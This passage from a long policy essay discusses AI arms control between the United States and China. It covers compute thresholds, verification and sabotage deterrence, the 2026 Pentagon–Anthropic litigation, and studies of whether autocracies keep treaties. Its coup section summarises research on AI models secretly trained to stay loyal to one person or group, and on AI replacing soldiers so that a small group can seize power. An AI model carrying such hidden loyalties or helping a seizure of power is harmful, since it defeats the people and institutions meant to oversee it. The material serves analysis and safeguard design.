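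| Years after setting the threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 1 | 102,000 | 140 MW |
| 2 | 36,000 | 50 MW |
| 4 | 4,500 | 6 MW |

After four years, the run would fit in an ordinary data centre and be far below the threshold, so no government would have to declare it. Even if the necessary compute halved only every 14 months, it would fall by about nine-tenths over those four years.

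This matters less for a country that wants to overtake its rival. It would probably still need a very large training run, because the rival would be using the better methods too. The problem is worse if the purpose is to prevent the spread of a particular ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, because somebody will eventually be able to train a model with that ability below any fixed threshold.

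Daley points out another gap, which is that developers can make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each problem. He defends training compute as a useful warning sign for now, and expects that the two governments would have to change what they monitor as the technology changes. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller runs but would also bring many more companies and laboratories under inspection. For the 4,500-chip run in the table, an inspector would need to sample about 1,800 chips instead of 27.

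### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control. Evidence that a country is complying tends to reveal secrets as well, as Coe and Vaynman found. Improvements in monitoring also improve spying. And no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept, as the 1963 dispute over inspections showed.

His more original claim is that these problems make one another worse. Suppose China agrees to report the total activity of its chips once a week. American analysts could combine those totals with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to work out when a laboratory was about to finish a model. They could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. China would therefore have reason to report less. The United States would then be less certain that China was complying, and opponents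 of the agreement in Washington would demand more access, which China would have even more reason to fear.

Opponents of an AI agreement could argue that a country could cheat by dividing a training run among many small sites. This is possible in principle, and nobody knows how well a government could conceal it. A similar dispute arose during the talks on a nuclear test ban, when scientists showed that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work.

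Daley mainly proposes monitoring that can separate evidence of compliance from other information and that lets the inspected government check what the monitors collected and kept. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk did something like this for missiles. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that this approach can work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

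He also wants American and Chinese experts to begin testing equipment together before their governments negotiate, to leave politicians fewer technical disputes to exploit. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, but it took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning unofficially. The dialogue led by Bessent and He could sponsor this testing without committing either country to a treaty.

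### The case against any AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg think all of this would be a mistake. They argue that the United States and China want incompatible world orders and that AI is a means of imposing one or the other, so China will join an agreement only if it expects to gain an advantage. They think China plans to cheat, knowing that courts will make American companies obey while the Communist Party lets Chinese ones ignore the rules. They also argue that because China is behind in advanced models and chips, anything that slows everyone down helps it catch up.

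They also consider arms control the wrong tool for AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with no visible change in anyone's inventory. Dodge and Hochberg say that processor time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or limited, and that companies' trade secrets make verification impossible. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the article's passage about inventories.

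Dodge and Hochberg think history also counts against a treaty. Besides Versailles, they cite Soviet cheating on later agreements, when American institutions ruled out cheating by Washington. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s gave other countries nuclear technology and training for peaceful purposes, and some of both ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg fear that Chinese proposals for an international AI organisation would spread American technology in the same way. They would instead deny China chips, software, cloud services and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible at home.

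Dodge and Hochberg may well be right about China's intentions. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. China's premier, they note, had offered to organise global AI governance only months before. But verification exists for governments that would cheat if they could. Even proof that Beijing would like to cheat would not show whether it could hide a 400-megawatt data centre, or whether the gain would be worth the risk.

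Dodge and Hochberg overstate the legal imbalance, though it does exist. American law did not stop the United States from repeatedly releasing fallout from underground tests in breach of the 1963 treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from several agreements that other governments were keeping. American companies would still find it harder to cheat than Chinese ones, because their staff can go to journalists, courts or Congress. Identical inspections would therefore give China more confidence than they gave the United States. American negotiators would have to ask for more access than China needed, which would give China a reason to call the terms unfair.

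Dodge and Hochberg's claim that nobody can count AI is partly wrong. Nobody can count the uses of a model, and a government can copy a model's weights onto a pocket-sized drive. But a large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, and the export controls they favour rely on those physical requirements. If American officials can enforce their new ceiling on the processing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, inspectors can count at least some compute. If officials can't enforce it, export controls have the same verification problem as a treaty.

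The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection. The proposed chip records and sealed devices are supposed to protect them, but no one has yet shown that they would do so against Chinese or American intelligence. Until someone does, both governments can reasonably refuse the more intrusive methods, and monitoring would consist mainly of counting chips and watching power use.

The argument that a treaty would slow the country in the lead applies to a limit on AI development, but not to Daley's rule, which would let both countries train any model they declared. The rule also would not require the United States to share technology, so Atoms for Peace is a poor comparison. Atoms for Peace is somewhat more like Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods, since a method for finding dangerous abilities in a model could also help a developer improve them.

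Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs will last five to ten years. If so, their policy would strengthen the United States' position at first and weaken it later. If the United States relied only on denial, China would eventually be able to make its own advanced chips, and there would be no agreed way of counting them. The United States might get better terms by negotiating while China still wants what it is withholding.

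### A lead that might be decisive

Daley's bargain works only if neither side expects to win outright. If a government believes that a lead in AI could become permanent, perhaps because advanced models would speed up the design of better ones, it would give up the advantage it hopes to gain by warning its rival. The leading country would therefore refuse monitoring, even though the country behind would welcome it.

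At the end of the September summit, Trump said the United States led China by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News. In April, the American government's own testers put the gap at about eight months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests in The Straits Times that confidence in the lead also gives Trump more freedom to approve talks. Chan still thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

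Coe and Vaynman's formula shows why it is so hard to reach an agreement when cheating could bring a decisive advantage. If the gain from cheating exceeds a certain level, about 32 in the illustrative case used earlier, even perfect monitoring would fail, because cheating would be worth more than everything the agreement offered. A lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI could easily be worth that much to a leader bent on conquest. The formula also assumes that the other side can still punish a successful cheater, which might not be true.

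Nobody knows whether such a lead is possible. Chinese developers have so far matched each American advance within 14 months, which suggests that leads have been temporary. A model able to do most AI research by itself could change that. Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the truth, because two governments that wrongly expected a decisive lead would race as hard as if one were possible.

### Deterring rivals with sabotage

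In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain such a race without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that any state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference in training, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it if nothing else worked.

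The proposal suits unscrupulous leaders because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. A ruler who expected to lose a data centre to an attack before finishing the model would have less reason to start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this deterrence already exists to some degree because data centres are large and vulnerable. They want governments to make it more stable by stating what they would attack and by building data centres away from cities.

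Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state may not be able to see when its rival is close to a dangerous advance. It might wait too long for its threat to work, or strike too early and attack a nuclear power over a commercial chatbot. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND also question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an obvious attack, but with AI it would have to strike first, based on an intelligence estimate.

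Sabotage might also achieve little, as it did against Iran's centrifuges. An AI developer that kept copies of its model elsewhere could resume training on other chips. The saboteur could make the project more expensive, but would not know how long the delay would last.

A defender of the proposal could reply that deterrence has never required certainty, and that even a moderate chance of losing equipment worth tens of billions of dollars would make a ruler hesitate. This is plausible for a ruler who wants to stay rich and safe, but less so for one who believes that finishing first would end all outside threats. A ruler who expects sabotage can also put data centres underground.

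That response would undermine any agreement on monitoring. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, but if China and the United States disclosed the locations of their data centres, each would also be showing the other what to target. The Iranian government gave this reason for keeping inspectors away from its uranium in 2026.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including in years when their armies fought. The United States and China could likewise promise not to attack each other's declared data centres and leave undeclared ones unprotected, which would give a selfish leader a reason to declare them. But each side would have to hand over its list before it could test the other's promise, and it could not take the list back.

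## Domestic law and a government's own military AI

Daley's scheme relies on national laws, which courts can enforce against companies. Enforcing them against the government is harder, because its leaders command the army, appoint the prosecutors and can often change the rules. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tested how far a supplier and the courts could restrain the American government.

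### Two limits in a contract

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions for national security work. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it forbade other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

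The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. It would probably have learned of a breach only if someone in the government or at a contractor reported it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in all contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, for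 example, and a promise to obey the law would not stop them from using a model to combine such records into profiles of millions of people.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat it as a danger to national security and designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

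### The supply-chain designations

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

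The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations. He called Anthropic a hostile party and warned that it might disable Claude during a military operation. But on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote "we are very close here". Lin later treated the email as evidence that the security argument was a pretext.

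### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused a statute that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It relied instead on its distrust of the company.

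On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but thought its motive was irrelevant under the statute.

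| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could Anthropic respond in time? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

The different wording of the statutes explains why one designation could fail and the other survive, but not why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority saw no retaliation because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. Lin gave more weight to what Trump and Hegseth wrote on the day they acted, attacking the company's politics and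 its "arrogance".

The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the military. Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both are partly right, because Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered but does train the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal common refusals but might miss rare ones.

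The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on updates Anthropic could make only in theory and refusals the company had already fixed. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The firm also asks whether a cloud provider that cuts off non-paying customers would now count as a supply-chain risk.

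Judge Karen Henderson raised a similar objection in her dissent. She wrote that a contractor would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Unless it takes the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, including Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

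### Elected officials or suppliers

The government has a serious argument, because voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid the defence of an ally, and its next chief executive may have worse judgement or fewer scruples. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or condition a critical technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit, which would make a weapon impossible for a commander to rely on.

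Anthropic agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. It claimed only that it could decline to sell its product for uses it considered unsafe, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon was free to switch. The penalties went much further than a change of supplier. According to evidence the government did not rebut, they would have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

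The argument for elected officials also assumes that something restrains them between elections. A standard of "all lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons. Hegseth's demand does not prove that he planned to misuse Claude, and neither court found that he did. A leader without scruples would want suppliers who cannot object, but a scrupulous defence secretary might want the same thing to avoid delays in wartime.

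Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit what the military could do, since OpenAI announced within hours of the break that it had a deal to supply the Pentagon. The two limits would have mattered more if every leading developer had insisted on them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Hegseth's January order applied to all AI contracts, so each company knew that a competitor could replace it if it refused.

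### What else binds the American executive

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the need is urgent. The secretary can also rewrite the directive without Congress's approval. Similarly, a later president could have reversed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons before a treaty made it binding.

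Congress has made such changes easier to see but has not forbidden them. Its annual defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days. The 2025 act added a yearly report on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The 2026 act, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers and bars it from using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also sets up a committee to study the military effects of much more advanced AI. The act does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill that would make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents.

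Congress's strongest power is refusing money. In 2003, it ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching vast numbers of personal records. But some of the programme's tools continued under other names at intelligence agencies, funded from a classified part of the budget. Software is easy to move between agencies. A general-purpose model is even harder to defund, because the same contract covers translating documents, planning deliveries and choosing targets.

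Courts can act only when somebody brings a case, which is difficult if the government's conduct is secret. In 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Anthropic could sue because Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties against it on social media, but a person whose records the Pentagon had secretly put into a model might never find out and so would not know to sue.

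Judges also defer most to the executive in wartime. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

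Courts can enforce openness rules more easily. On 23 November 2026, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records of Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology that Elon Musk helps to lead. Three watchdog groups say the panel breaks a law on public access to advisory committees, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Jackson has not yet ruled on that claim, but her order makes the evidence harder to destroy.

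Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, have better access to secret programmes than judges or journalists do, but they depend more on the president. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone.

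### AI laws that leave out armies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most comprehensive AI law in any democracy, does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The act forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, but it would not apply to an intelligence service that did so purely for national security. If the police then used the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the act would apply.

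One reason for the exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The act's preamble also says that international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI, which in practice leaves new rules on autonomous weapons to the consensus talks in Geneva. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention also excludes national defence.

American state laws do not directly constrain the federal government's military AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Even without that exclusion, the Constitution would prevent California from directly regulating how the Pentagon uses a model. The law can still help indirectly when a company sells similar models to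 the public and the military, because testing the public version may reveal a fault that both share.

### Regulators in China and Russia

China has regulated AI companies more closely than the United States has. Under regulations that took effect in 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must follow the government's content rules, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulations do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they do not apply to most military work.

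The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It can be very powerful against a company but has no independent authority over the leadership. Financial regulators were in a similar position in November 2020, when they stopped the payments company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest share sale in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators a few days earlier. They could act against him, one of China's richest men, because the leadership supported them.

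Even a Chinese leader who wanted to keep an AI agreement might struggle to make everyone comply. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local officials who wanted to protect industry under-reported emissions and switched off monitors. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a city that depends on a large AI company or data centre could have the same reason to hide a training run. China's civilian nuclear industry is a better precedent, since its regulators have a good reputation for technical competence despite answering to the party, and the IAEA inspects some of its plants. Competent officials and outside inspectors could partly make up for a regulator's lack of independence, at least for civilian work.

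None of these bodies can restrain the Chinese army, which belongs to the party. Xi commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission. The constitution makes him answerable to the national legislature, but the party controls the legislature too. Chinese law bars courts from hearing complaints about acts of state in national defence and requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work. A Chinese developer could quietly delay a military project, but it could not publicly refuse and then sue the defence ministry, as Anthropic did in the United States.

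Russia has fewer binding rules even for companies. President Putin sets its AI strategy by decree, and many Russian companies have signed a voluntary ethics code from 2021 that covers only civilian uses. Putin commands the armed forces, and since 2020 he has been able to ask the upper house of parliament to remove judges of the Constitutional Court. Under a law from March 2022, people can be imprisoned for up to 15 years for spreading what the state considers false information about the army, so someone who revealed that a Russian drone was choosing human targets by itself would take a greater risk than an American whistleblower.

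Law restrains an American president more than it restrains Xi or Putin, but mainly by exposing decisions and slowing them down. None of the three countries has a law that bans its army from using autonomous weapons.

### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

Rulers have also been limited, with or without courts, by their need for people to enforce their orders. David Hume pointed out in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that no ruler is strong enough to coerce a whole population alone. An Egyptian sultan or Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion", and he could not force his subjects to obey if enough of the guards refused.

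In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law.

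Refusal does not always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, other officers took over, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. A ruler can replace one general much more easily than thousands of soldiers and clerks who each do a little less than their orders require.

AI could remove the need for many of these people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and a colleague at the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone with access to a model's training could make it secretly loyal to a person or group, so that it appeared to serve the army or the public until they needed it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models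 for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

The first route is the most relevant to an unscrupulous leader who already holds office. They would not need to persuade any guards, and could also use AI to find disloyal ones. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff, plus many informers, to watch 16 million people. A government whose AI models could read every message would need far fewer staff, and the models would never warn the people being watched, as human staff might.

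Secret loyalties are the hardest danger to detect, because an inspector testing a model would have to find the particular situation in which it behaves differently. Developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of models, so a secret loyalty in one model could also pass to its successors.

Davidson and Finnveden want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for a coup, and to build those rules into the models. They recommend that independent experts check models for secret loyalties, and that developers protect the training process from tampering by their own senior staff. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that a legislature or court could use AI as good as the president's. They advise armies to buy from more than one supplier, because otherwise a single company with a secret loyalty in its model could control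 most of a country's forces. These safeguards would have to be in place before AI is capable enough to help much with a coup.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, warns of "AI henchmen" that would carry out any crime their owners ordered. It proposes that AI agents be built to refuse to break important laws, especially when they work for the government. This would restore some of the check that Hume's guards placed on a ruler, and it might be more reliable, because the ruler could not frighten or bribe the machine.

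A coup by machines alone is unlikely for now. AI is far from replacing an army, because drones need people to repair, refuel and load them. A new ruler also needs ordinary citizens to keep working. But plotters would not have to replace everyone. Small forces have often seized capitals while the rest of the army waited to see who would win, and automation would reduce the number of people the plotters had to trust.

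Another objection is that a model could refuse an order by mistake. A human soldier who refuses can explain why, and other soldiers can judge whether the reason is good. If every drone runs the same model, a mistaken refusal could disable the whole force at once, and an enemy could try to cause such a refusal. Many laws are also too vague for a machine to apply during a battle. A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. The model could obey ordinary military commands but refuse to arrest legislators, fire on peaceful crowds or help a president stay in office after losing an election.

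The safeguards also conflict. Sharing advanced models among several institutions prevents a monopoly, but gives spies more places to steal them and more people a chance to misuse them. Keeping them in one secure facility reduces those risks but makes a monopoly possible.

The hardest problem is that the leaders these safeguards are meant to restrain are among the people who would have to adopt them. A president could order a supplier to remove the refusals, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling would strengthen that demand. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, a company that built in a refusal to help with a coup might also be a supply-chain risk. The company could answer that a coup is unlawful, so refusing to help with one would not breach a contract for "all lawful uses". But the government's own lawyers would decide what was lawful, at least until a court ruled, and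 a coup might be over by then. Congress could give suppliers firmer protection by passing a statute that requires such refusals in military AI, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute.

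## Whether autocracies break more agreements

If parties, generals and courts can restrain a leader at home, governments without such checks might break more international agreements. Individual cases don't settle whether they do. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles under elected governments as well as under Hitler, and the Soviet Union mostly kept its missile agreements but broke the ban on biological weapons. Political scientists have therefore compared many governments and agreements.

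### The one kind of autocracy that did worse

In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) divided autocracies by type. She jointly modelled governments' decisions to sign an agreement and to comply with it, and allowed each government's choices to depend on who the other party was. The agreements she studied were not limited to arms.

Only one type of autocracy, which Chyzh calls bossism, complied with agreements less than democracies did. Bossism is a form of personalist regime, in which one person holds power and no party or army can check that person. A boss rules through a party but controls it, as Saddam Hussein controlled the Ba'ath Party in Iraq. Bosses were also more likely than democracies to sign agreements. Other autocracies differed from democracies slightly or not at all.

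Chyzh thinks that grouping all autocracies together may have led earlier researchers to find democracies more reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bosses keep 50% of their agreements, while democracies and all other autocracies keep 80%. If bosses sign a quarter of autocracies' agreements, autocracies as a group will keep 72.5% and look less reliable than democracies, even though three-quarters of their agreements are as likely to be kept as a democracy's.

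The other party's regime also mattered. Governments of every type were more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, and less likely to comply with it. They may have expected the boss to cheat and so seen little reason to comply themselves.

A boss is not necessarily unscrupulous. Regime type indicates how much a ruler can get away with, while scruples affect what the ruler wants to do. An elected leader without scruples would count as a democrat in Chyzh's study.

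### Leaders whose colleagues can remove them

In 2008, the political scientist Jessica Weeks offered an explanation for why some autocrats are more believable than others, based on audience costs, the punishment a leader can expect at home for making a public threat and then backing down. Researchers had assumed that voters made these costs higher in democracies. Weeks argued that an autocrat's colleagues can impose them too. To do so, they must disapprove of his backing down, be able to coordinate without him finding out, and expect to keep their own positions after removing him. For his threats to be believable, foreign governments must also be able to see that he is vulnerable.

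Nikita Khrushchev was vulnerable in this way. The officials who removed him in 1964 first secured the KGB's support, and he had no police force of his own to warn him. Nearly all of those officials kept their jobs. Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, controlled the security services themselves, and Saddam filled top posts with relatives who would have lost power with him.

Weeks tested her argument on military disputes between states and found that democracies were no better at making credible threats than most autocracies. The exceptions included personalist regimes and some monarchies, whose threats were less credible.

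Weeks's argument applies better to open withdrawal from an agreement than to hidden cheating. The argument is about threats, which have to be public to work, but a government can break a treaty in secret. A leader's colleagues will punish a breach only if they know about it and object. Soviet leaders after Stalin could remove one another, yet they approved a huge biological weapons programme, and the generals who knew about it were among those who wanted it.

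Alexandros Tokhi's article in Hallerberg and Kayser's *Varieties of Authoritarianism* (2014) examines how Middle Eastern states complied with the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For the chemical and biological treaties, he estimated a 70% probability of compliance in autocracies where institutions had limited the ruler for at least 35 years, and 46% in regimes with few limits. The gap was wider for the nuclear treaty. These estimates allow for differences in power and in the threats each state faced, but they come from a few countries in one region.

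Tokhi also found fewer nuclear violations where political factions competed and where non-oil exports made up a larger share of the economy. He reasoned that people who earn their living from foreign trade want to avoid sanctions, and can prevent violations if they have a say in policy. He used this to explain why Iran mostly complied with nuclear rules from late 2003 to 2005, when pragmatists and reformists led its nuclear policy, and why compliance worsened after conservatives pushed them aside.

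Iran began cooperating again after Hassan Rouhani's election in 2013, and Tokhi expected this to last as long as pro-trade factions could affect policy. But Rouhani was still president in 2019 when Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 agreement, a year after the United States had left it. The pro-trade faction had helped to reach the agreement but could not sustain it after the sanctions returned.

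### Which governments vote for arms control

Tobias Risse studied support for arms control rather than compliance with it. He used UN General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016 and classified 1,178 resolutions by hand. The Peace Research Center Prague reports that more democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. They were no more supportive of limits on nuclear weapons overall, but they favoured proposals from other democracies and were less supportive of those from autocracies.

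These votes have few consequences, because the Assembly's resolutions on arms are not binding. They show what a government is willing to endorse in public, which may differ from what its army does. The United States, a democracy, has voted with Russia and North Korea against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

In *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (2025), Risse also found that weaker states supported arms control less if they had a major power as a rival. Among major powers, having another major power as a rival made no substantial difference. Risse's explanation is that such a rivalry makes limits riskier but also more valuable, since both sides could avoid an arms race.

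Colin Gray claimed that the more hostile two states are, the less they can agree. This appears to hold for a small country beside a powerful enemy, as when Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty, but less well for the great powers whose arms races worried Gray. Even so, a government can vote for arms control in general while refusing every specific limit on its own weapons.

### States choose which treaties to join

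Comparing members of a treaty with non-members can be misleading, because governments decide for themselves whether to join. Imagine 100 governments, of which 20 want a certain weapon and will build it whatever they sign. If five of those 20 join a ban along with the other 80, only 6% of members will build the weapon, while all 15 non-members will. The ban will look very effective even though it changed nobody's behaviour.

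George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments comply with most treaties largely because most treaties require little more than what governments would have done anyway. A treaty that requires more also makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs stronger enforcement. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that governments have avoided difficult commitments.

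Jana von Stein used a statistical test to study the problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Countries that join the International Monetary Fund can promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Von Stein found that much of the promise's apparent effect came from earlier differences between the countries that made it and those that didn't. The promise mostly screened out governments that were unlikely to keep it.

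Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that this bias was a problem but disputed her result. They pointed out that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain the ones that join. When they compared similar countries with and without the commitment, they again found a substantial effect. Both sides studied the same commitment, so their disagreement shows how much the answer can depend on the statistical method.

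Some autocrats also sign treaties they intend to break. Hollyer and Rosendorff, in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, model a ruler who joins the convention and continues to torture to intimidate opponents. Joining increases the ruler's risk of prosecution after losing power, so a ruler who joins and tortures anyway shows a determination to do whatever is needed to stay in office. This logic fits weapons treaties less well, because a government that is building a banned weapon usually wants to keep it secret.

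### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed

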